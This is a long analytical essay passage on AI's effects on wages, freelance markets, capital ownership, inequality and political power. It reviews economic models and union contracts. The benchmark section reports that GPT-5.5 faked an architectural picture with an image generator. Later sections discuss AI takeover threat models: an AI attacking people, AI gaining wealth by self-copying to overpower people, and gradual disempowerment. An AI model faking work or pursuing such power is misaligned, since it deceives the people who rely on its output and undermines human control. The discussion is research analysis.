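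Spending records give some idea of the price difference. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for the expense management company Ramp, examined Ramp customers that had bought freelance work online in early 2022. The share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The firms that had relied on freelancers most added about 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancing, while the next most reliant group added 30 cents.

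Those ratios probably overstate the saving, because they leave out staff time and the other costs of using AI. Some of the firms, which were chosen because they were buying freelance work in 2022, would have stopped anyway. AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the new AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers.

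Freelance work shows some of the predicted pressure on pay. Siddiq and Zhang found that in work exposed to AI, education, experience and reputation became worse predictors of who won contracts, while price became a better one. According to UCLA Anderson Review, cheaper freelancers won 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed jobs by the end of the period. However, Siddiq and Zhang saw each freelancer's hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so they could show that clients moved to cheaper freelancers but not whether individuals cut their rates.

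Huxiu also reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average earnings per contract fell 13%. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category. These findings are compatible, because pay for a well-paid kind of work can fall as more people learn to do it. The 13% fall is far smaller than the collapse in pay that the argument predicts once a copy can do the whole job.

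### Tests on whole projects

Most freelance projects are still beyond AI. In the Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the best system matched the professional 15.8% of the time. The test has 240 real projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The score dates from July 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives 16.1% for the same system because testers had finished only 218 of the projects at that point.

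The projects paid about $600 on average, so at a 15.8% success rate a client breaks even when an AI attempt and the check of its work together cost about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who can't tell in advance which projects the AI will complete successfully could still pay less by hiring the freelancer, so the modest fall in freelance demand is about what one would expect.

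Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. AI could finish in minutes some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Replacement may therefore spread from one kind of task to another rather than from small jobs to large ones. For now, people also still have to check the work. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% it got from people. GPT-5.5 had also faked one architectural picture with an image generator.

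A much higher score would not mean that AI could replace the professionals. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are fairly self-contained, and well defined because somebody has already worked out what the client wants.

Replacement can also happen inside ordinary jobs, where neither payrolls nor freelance markets would show it. Suppose one worker in five gave AI two hours a week of work that used to go to a colleague. That would affect only about 1% of all working hours, and the colleagues might just do something else with the time.

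### Why automation raises pay in some jobs

Employment and pay don't have to fall together. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply their earlier work on expertise to AI. They propose that pay depends on the scarcity of the skills a job still needs after automation.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work and left problems that need training, so fewer people could do the job and pay rose. Inventory clerks' pay fell because computers took over more of their skilled record-keeping and left work that almost anyone could do. The two jobs could have the same exposure score even though their pay moved in opposite directions. If AI is having both effects in different jobs, they could cancel out, which would help explain why base pay in the payroll data differs so little between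 more and less exposed jobs.

AI can also make a task easy enough for less skilled people to do. Economists Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt call this simplification, and their model includes it alongside AI doing the task outright or helping those who already do it. The model predicts that generative AI will raise average wages by 21% and reduce wage inequality, because more people can compete for the same jobs. The Upwork results look like an early case of this, with credentials mattering less and cheaper freelancers winning more work. Established freelancers lose out from this change, even if workers gain on average.

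The 21% forecast is for AI that still leaves people plenty of tasks, so it doesn't contradict the models in which wages collapse once AI can do every task.

### What would count for or against the argument

Continuing falls in pay for tasks that AI does well would be the best evidence for this argument, because the price of a given level of AI ability drops severalfold a year. If freelance rates fell once and then levelled off, that would fit the argument less well, since many other things could cause it.

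If AI is the cause, the American employment gap should also spread to people in their thirties, dismissals should start to rise, and government surveys for 2025 and 2026 should show results closer to the payroll figures. If hiring of young people in exposed jobs recovers while their employers keep using more AI, the pandemic or interest rates will look like the better explanation.

Timing could help distinguish AI's effect from those other causes. The share of Upwork posts for video and animation work grew by about a third between 2023 and 2025, when AI was still poor at it. If a new model could suddenly do most such projects to a professional standard, demand for human video editors should drop within a year or so, whether a country's interest rates are rising or falling. If the editors' total earnings did not fall, that would be evidence against the argument.

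Higher wages across the whole economy would be much weaker evidence. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks and collapse only later, so wages could rise for several years whether or not they eventually collapse. All current data come from economies where AI cannot do every job.

The closest test available is an occupation where AI does almost all the work, and translation may be the first. If translators kept their numbers and pay for years after clients could get equally good work from a model, clients must be paying for something a copy can't supply. A collapse in translators' pay would support the argument for that occupation. But translators can still retrain for other work, so it would not test the argument's bleakest prediction, which is about what happens when there is no other work.

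## Working out who receives the income from copies

A translator can earn less because of a model that the client never uses, as long as the client could use it. In any pay negotiation, neither side will accept less than it could get by walking away, which economists call its outside option. Access to a copy of the model improves the client's outside option, so the client can negotiate a lower rate.

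### What a copy does to a pay negotiation

Suppose a translator's work is worth $100 an hour to an agency. An equally good replacement would cost $80 an hour, including recruitment and training, so the agency won't pay the translator more than that. The translator could earn $50 elsewhere and won't accept less. Any wage between $50 and $80 suits both, and if they bargain equally well they might settle halfway, at $65. Now suppose a model that can do the same work becomes available.

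| Situation | Agency's alternative | Translator's alternative | Likely wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model can do the job | $80 | $50 | $65 |
| A copy costs $60 an hour, including checks | $60 | $50 | $55 |
| Other agencies can use copies too | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| A copy costs $30 an hour | $30 | $40 | No deal |

In the second row, the translator still has the job and the agency hasn't bought any tokens, but pay has dropped by $10. American payroll records don't yet show such a fall. One likely reason is that the threat works only if a copy can do the whole job, and few copies can. The threat may already work for parts of jobs. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

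The union's leverage in a strike depends on the same comparison. If the agency employs 100 translators at $65 an hour for eight hours a day, it takes in $80,000 a day, pays $52,000 in wages and keeps $28,000. A strike costs it $28,000 a day until it can hire and train replacements. If that takes 60 days, the union can threaten a loss of almost $1.7 million. With copies at $60 an hour, the agency could do the same work for $48,000 a day and keep $32,000, which is more than it made before the strike.

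An employer can start copies on the morning of a strike only if it has access to spare compute and has already connected the AI system to its files. The copies must also be able to do the whole job. If they can do 70% of a translation but clients won't accept it without the other 30%, a strike by the people who do that 30% still prevents the employer from delivering translations.

### Training a copy of yourself

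Employers sometimes need a worker's help to build that worker's replacement. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) model a worker who can train an AI system to imitate their own skills or style. The worker may limit this training even though it has no direct cost to them and makes good results more likely.

The employer in the model sees results but not effort, so it pays a bonus for good results. The smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is

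bonus = c / (p₁ − p₀)

Here c is what the effort costs the worker, p₁ is the chance of a good result if the worker makes the effort, and p₀ is the chance if the worker leaves everything to the twin. The employer keeps the worker as long as

(p₁ − p₀) × V ≥ p₁ × bonus

where V is how much more a good result is worth than a bad one. With V at $200, some made-up values give:

| Training | Twin alone succeeds | Worker and twin succeed | Cost of effort | Average pay | Worker's gain after effort |
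|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Mostly helps the worker | 45% | 95% | $10 | $19 | $9 |
| Mostly helps the twin | 60% | 90% | $18 | $54 | $36 |
| Helps the twin even more | 70% | 90% | $18 | Employer would have to pay $81 | Nothing, replaced |

In the second row, training has made the job easier and the results better, yet the worker ends up with less because the employer no longer needs to pay much for the effort. In the third row, the twin often succeeds by itself, so a good result is weak evidence that the worker tried, and the employer has to offer a larger bonus. If training goes a little further, the worker adds only $40 of value for $81 of pay.

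The gain in the third row exists only because the employer can't watch the worker. An employer who monitored every keystroke could pay less. The risk of replacement doesn't depend on monitoring and is greatest where quality matters least. Wu and Sundararajan give the example of a picture for a blog post, as opposed to a painting for auction.

They also consider a worker who thinks only about the current period. This worker always trains the twin as much as possible because that makes today's work easier, but may lose the job in the next period. The twin can become outdated, however, which gives the employer a reason to keep the person who knows what has changed.

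Refusing to train a twin protects a worker only if colleagues refuse too. In Hanson's example of emulated lawyers, copies of one willing lawyer were enough to fill every vacancy. Agreements that bind a whole profession avoid this problem, and performers have some agreements of this kind.

### What performers won

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, negotiated a commercials contract in 2025 that covers digital replicas, which are AI-generated versions of a performer's voice or likeness. Advertisers need the performer's consent to create a replica, and they owe one and a half times the normal session fee when they use it to generate a performance.

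Video-game performers approved their own contract that July with 95% of the vote. According to Comics Beat's *Video Game Industry Actors Pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, they can suspend consent for new replica material during a strike. The studio therefore can't legally start the copies on the day the performers walk out, so the performers keep the bargaining power that the translators in the example lost.

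The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes the other terms. The performer must consent in a separate document or a specifically signed rider that includes a reasonably specific description of the use. For most uses, a studio can't get consent for future games when it first hires the performer. The studio pays for a replica's generated dialogue by the line, counting about ten words as a line. Within 90 days of a game's release, it must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay.

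Performers have less protection when a studio makes a replica from outside recordings or by typing a performer's name into a generator. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* notes that the studio still needs consent, with limited exceptions, but that the parties bargain freely over the price.

A studio can avoid replicas by inventing a performer who resembles nobody. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers state in a memorandum in the union's 2026 film and television contract that they don't intend to use such "synthetic performers" in human roles unless this brings "significant additional value" to the picture. That exception could allow many uses if synthetic performers become good and cheap.

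Most workers would find it hard to get even this much. Audiences pay for a particular actor's voice, but customers don't ask whose work a bookkeeping model learned from. A developer can train the model on the work of thousands of people and leave out anyone who objects.

### Where the customer's money goes

When a copy replaces a worker, the employer pays for AI instead of a wage and saves the difference. Competition may force the employer to pass that saving on to customers. The payment for AI goes to several owners.

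A million output tokens from GPT-5.5 cost $30 in May 2026, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of that was gross margin. At the data centre that serves Anthropic, capital accounts for about 90% of the combined cost of capital and electricity. If OpenAI's costs divide in the same way, OpenAI gets $15 of the $30, the owners and suppliers of chips and buildings get $13.50, and electricity takes $1.50. The $4 charged for Kimi K2.6 was probably close to cost, so on the same split $3.60 went to chips and buildings, 40 cents to electricity and almost nothing to the developer.

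Anyone can copy Kimi, so competition pushes its price down until it just covers the cost of compute. A developer that keeps its weights secret has more protection, but rivals can still imitate its methods or train on its model's answers. The income then goes to the owners of things that nobody can copy, such as chips, power, land, private data and established customer relationships.

Trammell and Patel give railways as a historical example in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Most of the growth from railways went to the people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, not to the railways' owners or engineers. In AI, chip makers are the clearest case so far. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and that this omission alone has lowered measured US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

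Expertise can be scarce too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy where compute is plentiful compared with people's time. AI that works independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use it cheaply for routine work and concentrate on the problems it can't solve. AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable people most, but the economy produces less than it would with independent AI. Both results apply only while some people know things that AI doesn't.

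### Whether a few laboratories can keep the profits

How long a leading laboratory can charge extra depends on how soon an open model catches up. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts the best open model 3.4 months behind, down from almost ten months around December 2024.

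These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. If the same ratio holds now, a gap of 3.4 months on public tests means a gap of about six months on work the developers haven't seen.

Even a three-month lead can be worth a lot. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in October 2026 comes to $16 billion a quarter. If half of that is gross margin, a three-month lead brings in $8 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024. But the laboratory has to spend much of this on the next model to keep its lead, so high revenue doesn't guarantee that its shareholders will receive much.

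The newsletter Interconnects describes a market with two parts. The best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, and many people pay for them. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls steeply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to spread in repetitive automation, while closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which outsiders can't download.

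The evidence suggests that ordinary bookkeeping or translation will probably sell near the cost of compute, and that the laboratories will profit from whatever only the newest models can do. But competition from open models depends on developers continuing to publish them. A developer that sells near cost can't recover its training costs from those sales, so it needs money from another business, a government or patient investors. If that funding stops, the gap between open models and the laboratories' newest models could widen again.

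### What owning a little does for a household

For a household, what matters is whether it owns any of these scarce things. Consider two households that each earn $50,000 in wages. One has no savings. The other has $100,000 in a broad share fund that pays it $4,000 a year. If wages halve every three years, the fund's payments double every three years, and consumer prices stay the same, their incomes are:

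| Year | Wages of each household | Income with no assets | Income with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $54,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| 6 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $28,500 |
| 9 | $6,250 | $6,250 | $38,250 |
| 12 | $3,125 | $3,125 | $67,125 |

The second household ends up richer than it started, but first it loses almost half its income. It could sell shares to keep spending $54,000 a year. If share prices rise as fast as the payments, it would have about 15% of its shares left after year 12, worth roughly $240,000. A household that started with only $50,000 in the fund and tried to keep up its spending would run out of shares in year 5, before the largest gains. Trammell and Patel note that share prices could fall while dividends rise, in which case a household would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

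Hanson thinks people could live well on assets in such an economy, but only if they own them before wages collapse. For people who don't have enough, he favours insurance bought beforehand that pays out if machines take most jobs. An insurer could hold shares in chip makers and similar firms, which would probably be worth most when it had to pay claims. Premiums should be cheap while few people expect this to happen, but households with no money to spare still couldn't afford them.

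Ownership is very unequal now. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others own little except a house, which robots don't need. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value is in the building and its neighbours rather than the land.

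### Whether inequality would grow without limit

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep rising because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers remove this check on inequality. Trammell and Patel conclude that without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

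Small differences in returns can compound into large differences in wealth. If one family earns 25% a year and another 20%, and both reinvest everything, the first family's fortune grows about eightfold relative to the second's in 50 years and 59-fold in a century. Large investors already have access to deals that small ones don't, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

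Their remedy is for countries to agree on a tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. Owners can shift capital out of a country that taxes it simply by building their next factory elsewhere. If they redirect their investment this way, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A tax on land and natural resources would avoid this problem, but they earn only about 5% of world income, so it couldn't raise enough to limit inequality.

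*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) replies that labour's share of income reaches zero only in an extreme case, where either people have no advantage in any task or the return on new capital stays above what investors require, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, new machines must keep earning 33% a year indefinitely. If neither condition holds, capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

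Albrecht is right that a rising share needn't reach 100%. But the gap between the two families in the example comes from their different returns, and it keeps growing as long as those returns differ, even if wages still make up a quarter of income.

Albrecht's objection to the tax seems stronger. If savers require a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that capital must earn 10% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, which lowers wages as long as machines still help workers. In this model, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so giving them all the revenue wouldn't fully compensate them. The objection weakens as wages approach zero, because workers then have little wage income to lose, but it is a good reason not to introduce a heavy capital tax decades before that happens.

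In *Dos Capital*, Zvi reports another reply from Tom Holden, who argues that governments should tax consumption because what people consume matters more than what they own. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, needn't discourage saving. But it would leave ownership concentrated, and they want to spread the power that comes with ownership.

Others doubt that inequality would be a problem. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone's material wants are met, and expects people to keep paying for work by other people. But even if robots can make everything, the household in the third column of the table still has no way to pay for it. Zvi thinks extreme inequality could be acceptable, but that people without capital would need transfers to survive.

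Those transfers could be small relative to the economy, since 6% of an economy ten times as large would replace everything workers earn now. Preventing a few fortunes from outgrowing all the others would require much heavier taxes. Much of the disagreement with Trammell and Patel is about which of these goals a government should pursue.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Even if wages eventually collapse, workers could be better off before then with a smaller share of income. The average hourly wage is labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% but raises output from $100 to $130 an hour, the wage rises from $60 to $65.

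Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy the labour share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so more automation would raise average wages in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

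The proof is more convincing than the estimates. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in labour's share λ changes wages by

λ × ln(k) − 1 per cent

where k is capital per hour worked. If the share is 0.6 and k is $200, wages rise by 2.2%. If one writes the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the formula says they fall by 2.0%. A real effect can't depend on the choice of unit, so these estimates are weak evidence about what more automation would do.

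The argument also assumes competition. If labour's share shrinks because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. This is another reason it matters how far behind open models are. Average pay can also rise while many people's pay falls.

### Ways to share the capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing AGI systems to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. In a simple case, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. Suppose the stock is worth $100 trillion and grows 20% a year before tax. A 15% tax raises $15 trillion in the first year but cuts growth to 2%. A 4% tax raises $4 trillion in the first year and leaves growth at 15%, so after eleven years it raises more each year than the 15% tax would.

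Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how to raise the money and classify proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself:

| Proposal | What people receive | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Owners who keep giving and expect each other to |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | A state that can keep taxing firms and chooses to keep paying |
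| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | A state that manages the fund for its citizens |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Enforceable shareholder rights, and perhaps limits on selling |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down some equipment | Switches that owners can use but accidents and attackers can't |

One advantage of shares over taxes is that a fund or citizen who owns them still receives dividends if the company moves abroad, whereas a government may lose the tax revenue. Alaska's fund already pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. Universal basic services would go further than Norway does by also providing food and housing.

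People who receive cash can buy shares with it or rely on future payments. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital instead: people may save too little, a large fund may get better returns than small savers, and widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners.

In the household example, suppose capital income across the country starts at an average of $40,000 per household and doubles every three years. A 10% levy, shared equally, would pay the household without assets $4,000 in the first year and $64,000 in year 12, the same as the other household gets from its fund. This works only if the levy doesn't drive investment away and the government keeps collecting it from owners who no longer need anyone's labour.

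If owners or governments stopped sharing, people could use the kill switches to turn off machines, much as strikers now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed switch on critical infrastructure would be very dangerous. They also point out that rich countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value, especially the elderly, without kill switches.

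## Judging whether people keep political power

Every plan for sharing the income from copies relies on a government that keeps collecting the money and paying it out. Governments look after people today partly because voters can remove them and partly because they need people to pay taxes, do the work that companies profit from, serve in the army and staff the offices that carry out decisions. If copies could do all of this, with robot bodies where necessary, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself.

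### A government's return on its citizens

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt.

Copies weaken the first reason directly. Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, which raises that person's earnings by $20,000 a year for forty years. At a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $240,000. If copies push wages down until the same education adds only $2,000 a year, it gets back $24,000. Voters may still want to fund that education, but it no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but that this won't keep teachers employed if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

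Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing what their citizens produce. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, but they expect that share to rise as governments come to depend on AI companies.

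They think AI would be worse than oil for people's political power. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and armed forces.

The comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because a cheaper rival to an AI system can appear much faster than a cheaper rival to an oil field. If competition keeps AI companies' profits small, a government can't fund itself from them. But it can tax the owners of chips, power plants and land instead, so its revenue still doesn't depend on what ordinary people earn.

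### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil wealth doesn't always ruin a country's politics. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found the oil. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

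Norway's case is the best historical evidence against the pessimistic view, because many rich countries would likewise get AI after building their institutions. However, Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs workers, soldiers and officials. Every oil state has still needed some of these people, so we can't tell from history whether elections alone would let people keep political power.

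Dictatorships also vary in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who explain such differences by how much rulers fear for their survival, because a ruler who expects a revolt builds clinics to prevent one.

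Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot plots early and put down uprisings with drones. If they are right, people in dictatorships have much more to fear from copies than people in democracies.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize power and no ruler plans it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people, which limits how badly they can treat us.

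AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, politics and culture. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so companies mostly make what households want, but households would have less influence if AI reduced their income. In politics, soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and that check would weaken if AI replaced them. States that depended on citizens for taxes and armies also had reason to educate them and extend their rights. Kulveit and colleagues take this argument from the historian Charles Tilly. In culture, an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but it could last much longer if AI systems also spread it.

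Each decision to replace people with AI could look sensible at the time. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts may fall behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it faster in others, as when a company uses its AI profits to lobby against regulation. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

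Even a generous government could make people more dependent. If it taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living, but they rely on the government's payments while it no longer needs their taxes. Owning capital may not be enough to protect people's political power either. England's landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

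People might be much richer than today even while they lose power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

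### Whether people would act in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People in real societies notice what is happening, organise and fight back. They also react to what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing power to AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or political upheaval well before AI can do most jobs, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

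This makes a quiet, gradual loss of power less likely, but Jedlička doesn't establish that people would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but worry that AI-funded lobbying and AI-made media would weaken it.

Voters in democracies could pass protective laws while employers and armies still need people, but they may see little reason to. If wages rise before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, workers could have the most bargaining power just when they feel most comfortable. The laws would also have to remain in force under later governments that need voters less.

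Some protections are easier to set up early. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest building AI police and military forces only under the joint control of several groups, so that no single leader could use them in a coup.

They also expect AI to help citizens. An AI adviser could let a voter judge a complicated policy with little effort, which would give politicians more reason to solve problems than to appear to solve them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with automated institutions. But Bostrom and Shulman note that AI could make dictators harder to overthrow, and advice about voting helps only while votes affect political decisions.

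Wealth is a further threat to democracy. Thompson and colleagues warn that inequality could give the shareholders of AGI companies "overwhelming political power". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. That seems fair for long-established democracies over the next several years. It is harder to defend if copies can do every job, because elections would then have to protect people who have little economic or military importance.

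### An election decided by copying

If digital minds ever get the vote, copying could decide elections. Shulman and Bostrom call the extra voters "voting-clones".

Suppose a million people vote on a proposal, with 300,000 for it and 700,000 against. The country also has 1,000 digital citizens, all in favour. Each makes 400 copies of itself the day before the vote:

| Rule | Votes for | Votes against |
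|---|---|---|
| No copying | 301,000 | 700,000 |
| 400 copies each, one vote per mind | 701,000 | 700,000 |
| No more than 10 copies each | 311,000 | 700,000 |
| Copies share the original's vote | 301,000 | 700,000 |

If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, running 400,000 copies for one day costs about $1.1 million. The other side could respond by running its own copies, and the result would then depend on who could pay for more hardware.

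Welfare payments have the same problem. Suppose the government divides $10 billion a year equally among its million people, so that each gets $10,000. If copies qualify too, and each costs $1,000 a year to run, making more is worthwhile until there are 10 million minds and each gets $1,000. That is enough to run a copy but not enough for a person to live on. Allocating the money according to how much life it buys would be even worse for people, since what keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

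### Quotas, shared votes and endowments

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying AI systems by comparing copying to human reproduction. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would surely restrict the machine's use. They suggest three kinds of rule to limit copying.

A quota on how many copies each mind may make works in the example, but somebody has to enforce it inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and forgets everything else it saw. The state could also limit the political power of illegal copies, which would remove much of the incentive to make them.

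Under vote sharing, an original and its 400 copies each get 1/401 of a vote, so copying adds no voting power. But a faction could instead train 400,000 new minds that agree with it and aren't copies of anyone. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a given cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Vote sharing could also be unfair to a copy that has lived independently for decades and no longer agrees with its original.

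A duty to endow requires whoever makes a copy to set aside enough money for its needs. At a 5% return, $20,000 would cover upkeep of $1,000 a year indefinitely. This protects the welfare budget, because each new mind has its own income. It protects elections less well, because the $8 billion needed to endow the 400,000 copies in the example would stop most factions but perhaps not the richest.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. This criticism is somewhat persuasive here, because it isn't obvious whether thousands of sessions running from the same weights should count as one voter or thousands.

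The simplest solution is to continue giving AI systems no vote. This would protect human majorities, but Shulman and Bostrom caution that some digital minds might have interests that matter as much as ours. Excluding them could then resemble past injustices against groups of people. Copies could also campaign without having votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech may need adapting for AI, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can spend.

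### The case for letting AI systems own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The purpose is to protect people by giving such systems a reason to trade instead of fight.

Their argument starts from a game with illustrative payoffs:

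| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Giving AI only a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable.

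Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains a payoff of 3 from every such trade, and they can keep trading as long as nobody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That isn't always true. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only

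3 / 0.001 = 3,000

and attacking is better. Trade wins only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, that allows a discount of about 20% a year, but with one a week it allows only about 3%. The discount should also include the risk that trading suddenly stops, for example because the AI system expects its developer to replace it. So the argument works best when trade is frequent and both sides expect it to last.

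Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AI systems rights before they are dangerous, as a sacrifice that would signal that people intend to cooperate. They also accept that trade stops protecting people if AI systems run short of something people also need to live, such as energy.

### An owner that can copy itself

Property rights could also help AI systems gain enough wealth to overpower people. This risk is greater because an AI system that owns property can copy itself to do more work. Suppose it has a rare skill that sells for $10 an hour, and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. A person with the same skill who works 2,000 hours a year earns $20,000. A thousand copies that each work 8,000 hours a year make a profit of $72 million.

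The profit from copying a skilled AI disappears once a rival model learns the same skill, so copying alone doesn't produce unlimited wealth. To stay rich, the AI would have to buy scarce things such as land or chip factories. It would have some advantages over people, since it doesn't need to retire or pay for a house.

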